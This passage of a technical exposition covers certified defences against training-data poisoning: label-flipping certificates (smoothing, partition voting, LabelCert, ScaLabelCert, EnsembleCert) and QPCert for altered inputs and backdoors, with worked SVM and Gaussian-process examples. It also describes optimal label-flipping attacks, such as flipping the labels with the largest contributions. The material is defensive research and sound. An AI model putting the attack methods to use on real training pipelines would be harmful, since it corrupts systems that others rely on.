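In the example with 15 equally weighted points, random flips at a rate of q = 0.1 produce the wrong class about once in 30,000 trials. The formula then gives 2.5, so it certifies two flips, although this smoothed classifier can withstand seven. The bound uses only p and q, so it must hold for the most fragile model that could have produced the same p. A tighter bound in the same work certifies roughly twice as many flips but takes more computation.

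Running the experiment directly would require training a huge number of models. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using ridge regression on fixed features, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. This lets them bound the chance of a wrong class with the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, instead of estimating it from random trials. The guarantee is then certain rather than very probable, but the bound is looser. In the 15-point example, the bound on the chance of a wrong class is one in 2,100, and the certificate covers one flip instead of two.

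The results were still much better than having no defence. For photographs of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training labels, at most 23 chosen flips were enough to change more than 99 per cent of an undefended classifier's predictions. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3 per cent against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more up to 175 flips. Without any attack, however, the smoothed classifier was less accurate on the digits 1 and 7, at 94.5 per cent compared with 99.1 per cent for the undefended classifier.

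Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, replaced random relabelling with a vote. Their method divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each label belongs to one part, so one flip can change at most one vote. If 600 of 1,000 models choose one class and 299 choose the runner-up, 150 flips can at worst narrow the vote to 450 to 449, which leaves the predicted class unchanged.

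The division must not depend on the labels, or an attacker could affect two parts with one flip. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images by their pixel values. They also learn features from all the images without labels, so that each model needs only a few labels. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

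| Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With k models, the certificate cannot exceed k/2. The first two medians are very close to that limit, which suggests that the method of proof limited them more than any weakness in the models did. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each model with fewer labels.

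Both methods assume that the attacker can change only the labels. When Levine and Feizi also allowed the attacker to insert or delete training images, the best median certificate on CIFAR-10 covered only nine insertions or deletions, and the vote was 70 per cent accurate.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately at some input, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones there. The reasoning is that with more poison than this, a typical sample of n examples contains some. The paper proves the conjecture for several simple problems. If it holds in general, voting among separately trained models is the best possible approach up to a constant factor, and better certificates will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

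Two of their cases show how the share of the data an attacker must corrupt depends on the structure of the inputs. In the first, the inputs already fall into k recognisable clusters and the labels only name them, so the attacker must corrupt about 1/k of the data. In the second, the inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise, and with m possible inputs corrupting about 1/m of the data is enough. A GP with a very short length-scale is close to the second case. Classifying the digits 1 and 7 is close to the first. On that task, a specialised version of the voting method certified every correctly classified image, 95.5 per cent of the total, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

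### An exact certificate for the SVM

Smoothing and voting treat the underlying model as a black box. LabelCert, by Sabanayagam and colleagues, instead uses the SVM's equations. It was the first certificate against label flipping for kernel SVMs, and it is exact.

The difficulty is that the best coefficients α depend on the labels ỹ that the attacker chooses, a two-level problem that earlier researchers had solved only approximately. LabelCert removes the inner level by replacing "α is the best solution" with conditions that only the best solutions satisfy. The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues used the same conditions, which sort the training points into three groups according to whether their coefficient is zero, C or in between. The 2012 calculation was valid only while no point changed group, but LabelCert searches over every possible grouping together with the labels.

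The score still contains products of unknowns, such as ỹᵢαᵢ, and optimisation software handles linear expressions far better. Since ỹᵢ is either 1 or −1, this product is either αᵢ or −αᵢ. A new variable zᵢ can replace it, with a few linear inequalities that force zᵢ to take the correct value. The remaining products can be replaced in the same way, and yes-or-no variables record which group each point belongs to. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and everything else is linear. The program finds the lowest possible score, with positive scores meaning the original class. If that score is above zero, the prediction is certified. If not, the solution contains the flips that change the prediction.

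With m training points, the program has 3m yes-or-no variables: one per point for whether its label is flipped, and two for the point's group. In the worst case, the time to solve it grows exponentially with m. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts the program's practical limit at a few hundred training points. Exhaustive search becomes impractical with even fewer. There are 6,195 ways to flip between one and four of 20 labels, and about 10²⁷ ways to flip 20 of 200.

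### Wide networks and citation graphs

The certificate also applies to infinitely wide neural networks, because they are equivalent to SVMs with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a finite network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Increasing w from 10,000 to 1,000,000 reduces this bound by a factor of only 6.7, so a certificate that holds by a narrow margin for the infinitely wide network may fail for the finite one.

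*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) writes the training procedure into the optimisation problem, so it does not need the infinite-width assumption. Solving that problem fully gives both the most damaging attack and an exact guarantee.

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert mainly on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them as well as their features. The method suits these networks because users often have thousands of linked items but only a few labels. One dataset, a two-class version of Cora-ML, contains scientific papers linked by citations. The models had ten labelled papers from each class, so a budget of 5 per cent allowed one flipped label. Against one flip, the certified accuracy was 79.1 per cent for the best graph network and 22.7 per cent for a network that ignored the citations. With links,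 each paper's classification depends on the labels of many others, so each label matters less.

At a budget of 20 per cent, or four flips, no model had any certified predictions. On a random sample of 50 unlabelled papers, however, the collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40 per cent of the predictions of each graph network shown would survive any one choice of four flips. The three-point example showed the same contrast, since one flip could change any one of the predictions but never two at once.

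The collective results also levelled off. When the budget rose from 20 to 25 per cent, the share of surviving predictions fell by only 0.8 percentage points for two of the networks and did not fall at all for a third. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know why. Part of the reason may be that an attack that pushes every prediction towards one class does not change predictions already in that class. The ranking of the networks also depended strongly on the dataset, so these experiments do not identify a generally robust design.

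### Strong regularisation makes the problem easy

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found conditions under which the hard search is unnecessary. Their method, ScaLabelCert, gives exact certificates for datasets with tens of thousands of labels.

The key is a small value of C, the cap on the SVM's coefficients. The slope of the quantity that SVM training minimises, with respect to one coefficient αᵢ, is

Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1

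No coefficient can exceed C, so the sum is at most C Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)|, whatever the labels are. If this bound is at most 1 for every training point, the slope is never positive, so raising a coefficient never makes the result worse. Every coefficient therefore rises to C for any labelling of the data. No point gets beyond the margin, so every point stays in the one of the three groups whose coefficient is C.

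The attacker can then no longer influence the coefficients, the part that made the SVM hard to analyse. The predicted class is the sign of Σ yᵢk(xᵢ, x∗), a sum in which each label is weighted by the similarity of its training input to the test input.

Sorting the labels by contribution is enough to find the best attack on such a vote. A label's contribution is positive if it supports the predicted class, and S is the total of all contributions. Flipping a label with contribution c lowers the total by 2c, so the class changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. Flipping the largest contributions first changes the class with the fewest flips, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

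Kernel regression needs no condition on the regularisation, because its prediction weights do not depend on the labels. The regularisation strength, λ, corresponds to the noise variance in the GP mean. The contributions are aᵢ(x∗)yᵢ, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions, as in the attack on kernel ridge regression described earlier, is therefore the best possible attack on a single prediction, and counting the flips gives the certificate.

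With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class. ScaLabelCert finds the fewest label flips that would raise each competing class's score above the predicted class's score, then takes the smallest of these numbers. This result is also exact for a single model.

### Three labels, one flip

The table applies these rules to the three-point example at input 1, with all labels +1. For the SVM, the condition is strictest for the middle row of the kernel matrix, whose entries sum to 2.21, so C must be at most 0.45, and the table uses C = 0.4.

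| Model | Contributions of the three labels | Clean prediction | After flipping the middle label | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP mean, noise variance 0.1 | 0.097, 0.802, 0.097 | 0.996 | −0.607 | 0 |
| GP mean, noise variance 3 | 0.115, 0.215, 0.115 | 0.445 | 0.015 | 1 |
| SVM, C = 0.4 | 0.243, 0.400, 0.243 | 0.885 | 0.085 | 1 |

With a noise variance of 0.1, the middle label contributes more than half of the total, so flipping it changes the class. With a noise variance of 3, it contributes 0.215 of a total of 0.445, just under half, and no single flip changes the class, though two flips can. At input 0, however, the nearest label still contributes 0.232 of 0.356, more than half, so the prediction there has no certificate even with a noise variance of 3.

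The clean prediction has fallen from 0.996 to 0.445. This does no harm if the user needs only the sign, but the model can no longer learn an exception. Suppose the labels 1, −1 and 1 are all correct. With a noise variance of 3, the prediction at the middle input is still positive, at 0.015, so the predicted class is wrong. If no single false label at that input can change the predicted class, a single true one cannot change it either. Student-t noise and relevance pursuit face the same trade-off in regression, but here statistical evidence cannot help distinguish the two cases, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible flip.

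Sorting the weights also gives a guarantee for regression, but only if the errors have a known maximum size, as the example of the misplaced decimal point showed. If at most r recorded values are wrong, each by no more than b, the GP mean moves by at most b times the sum of the r largest absolute weights. With a noise variance of 0.1, an error of up to 0.5 in one value can move the prediction at input 1 by up to 0.40.

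### Are more partitions better?

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained a single SVM with a small C on all 50,000 labels. It kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the labels. Levine and Feizi's method had certified nothing beyond 500 flips, but it used at most 1,000 models, and with that many it could not have certified more on any data. The SVM's kernel came from an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer, applied to features that another network had learned without labels. This is in effect a linear kernel on those features, so the features account for much of the result.

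A second method, EnsembleCert, uses this exact knowledge in the voting approach. The older proof assumes that one flip is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose that four of five models vote for one class and one for another. Changing the result takes two votes, so the older proof certifies one flip. If each of the four would need ten flips to change its vote, the attacker needs 20, and the certificate is 19. EnsembleCert finds which votes the attacker could change to alter the result with the fewest flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly at this size.

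The exact numbers are higher with fewer partitions, at least for strongly regularised models, which contradicts the case for dividing the data finely. With kernel regression and λ = 100, the median number of certified flips on CIFAR-10 was 219 with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, the median was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. With very weak regularisation, one flip often did change a model's vote, and more partitions gave higher medians. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions.

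These medians are for correctly classified images only, and 219 is still well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported for 1,000 partitions with a different classifier, so the 2026 results do not set a new record for median certified flips. They do show that some models are better left whole or nearly whole. For the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of almost 80 per cent at the point where the best partitioned version fell to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not run an undivided kernel regression on the larger datasets because it needs the full table of similarities between training points, which has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10. The SVM with a small C never uses that table to make a prediction.

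The SVM result can still reduce accuracy, because it requires C to be below a threshold even if a larger value would classify better. Mohgaonkar and colleagues varied C on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy in the permitted range was competitive, though not always the highest. The condition also becomes stricter as the data get denser. If 1,000 training points are so close together that all their similarities are near 1, C can be no more than about 0.001. Such a small C is tolerable with good features, because a simple similarity vote then works well. The vote would probably work much less well on data where the class changes over short distances.

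### What the certificate covers in a Gaussian process

A GP user can apply the kernel regression certificate directly by coding the classes as +1 and −1, fitting an ordinary GP regression and taking the sign of the mean. The proof is exact for any kernel, as long as the hyperparameters do not depend on the labels.

Most users do change the weights. In the certified case above, all labels are +1 and the noise variance is 3. If the middle label is flipped and the noise variance stays fixed, the prediction is 0.015 and the class does not change, as the certificate guarantees. If the user then refits the noise variance to the corrupted labels by maximising the marginal likelihood, it falls to about 1.16, the prediction becomes −0.036 and the class changes. The certificate was correct for fixed weights, but refitting to the flipped label changed the weights.

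A user could keep the guarantee by choosing the hyperparameters without the suspect labels, for example from a small trusted set. An exact certificate for the whole procedure would have to cover every set of flips and the hyperparameters each set leads to, and the marginal likelihood is not convex in the hyperparameters.

The certificate also does not cover GP classification with a logistic or probit link. In these models, each label's effect on the latent function depends on the function's value at that point, so flipping one label changes the effects of all the others. The contributions are therefore no longer fixed numbers that can be sorted. LabelCert solves a similar problem for the SVM, but it relies on conditions that become linear once binary variables are introduced, and the logistic and probit functions are nonlinear. The flipping likelihoods designed for wrong labels do not provide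 a certificate either, because they model how often errors occur and not the worst possible set of flips.

Even for GP regression on labels, the certificate guarantees only the predicted class. The mean can fall a long way towards zero without crossing it, as in the drop from 0.445 to 0.015, so any confidence measure based on the mean can be badly wrong while the certificate holds.

### Certificates for altered inputs

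An attacker may alter the training inputs instead of the labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies SVMs and wide networks against this. It assumes that the user has verified some of the data and that the attacker can move each unverified input by at most a distance δ.

Altered inputs affect an SVM only through the kernel, so the method, QPCert, calculates the lowest and highest values each kernel entry could take. It then uses the SVM's optimality conditions, much as LabelCert does, to look for the worst prediction within those limits. It also covers backdoor attacks by widening the limits on the similarities between the test input and the training points.

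QPCert is conservative because it treats the kernel entries as if they could vary independently. In the three-point example, moving the middle input by 0.1 can raise its similarity to one neighbour from 0.607 to 0.667. The same move lowers its similarity to the other neighbour, but QPCert allows both to rise together. Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with actual attacks and found that they agreed closely for small δ but not for larger values.

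The guarantees are still useful when the alterations are slight. On the two-class Cora-ML data, QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter every labelled paper, whereas a method that allows arbitrary changes to each corrupted example could certify none. The assumption that the attacker can alter all the unverified data can also be too pessimistic, since they may control only a small part of it. Gosch and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other learners whose training is a quadratic problem, which would include kernel ridge regression, but they do not work out that case.

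Other recent certificates cover several kinds of corruption. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers flipped labels and altered links in a graph. Its label certificate works on large citation graphs, whereas LabelCert is limited to a few hundred labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses smoothing to certify models against attackers who change both the inputs and the labels of some training examples. Adding random label noise helped only on datasets with two classes. For the digits 1 and 7, the certificates held with up to 3.5 per cent of the training set corrupted, provided the change to each image was small. Levine and Feizi's earlier certificates for the same digits reached 46 per cent, but they assumed that only the labels were corrupted.
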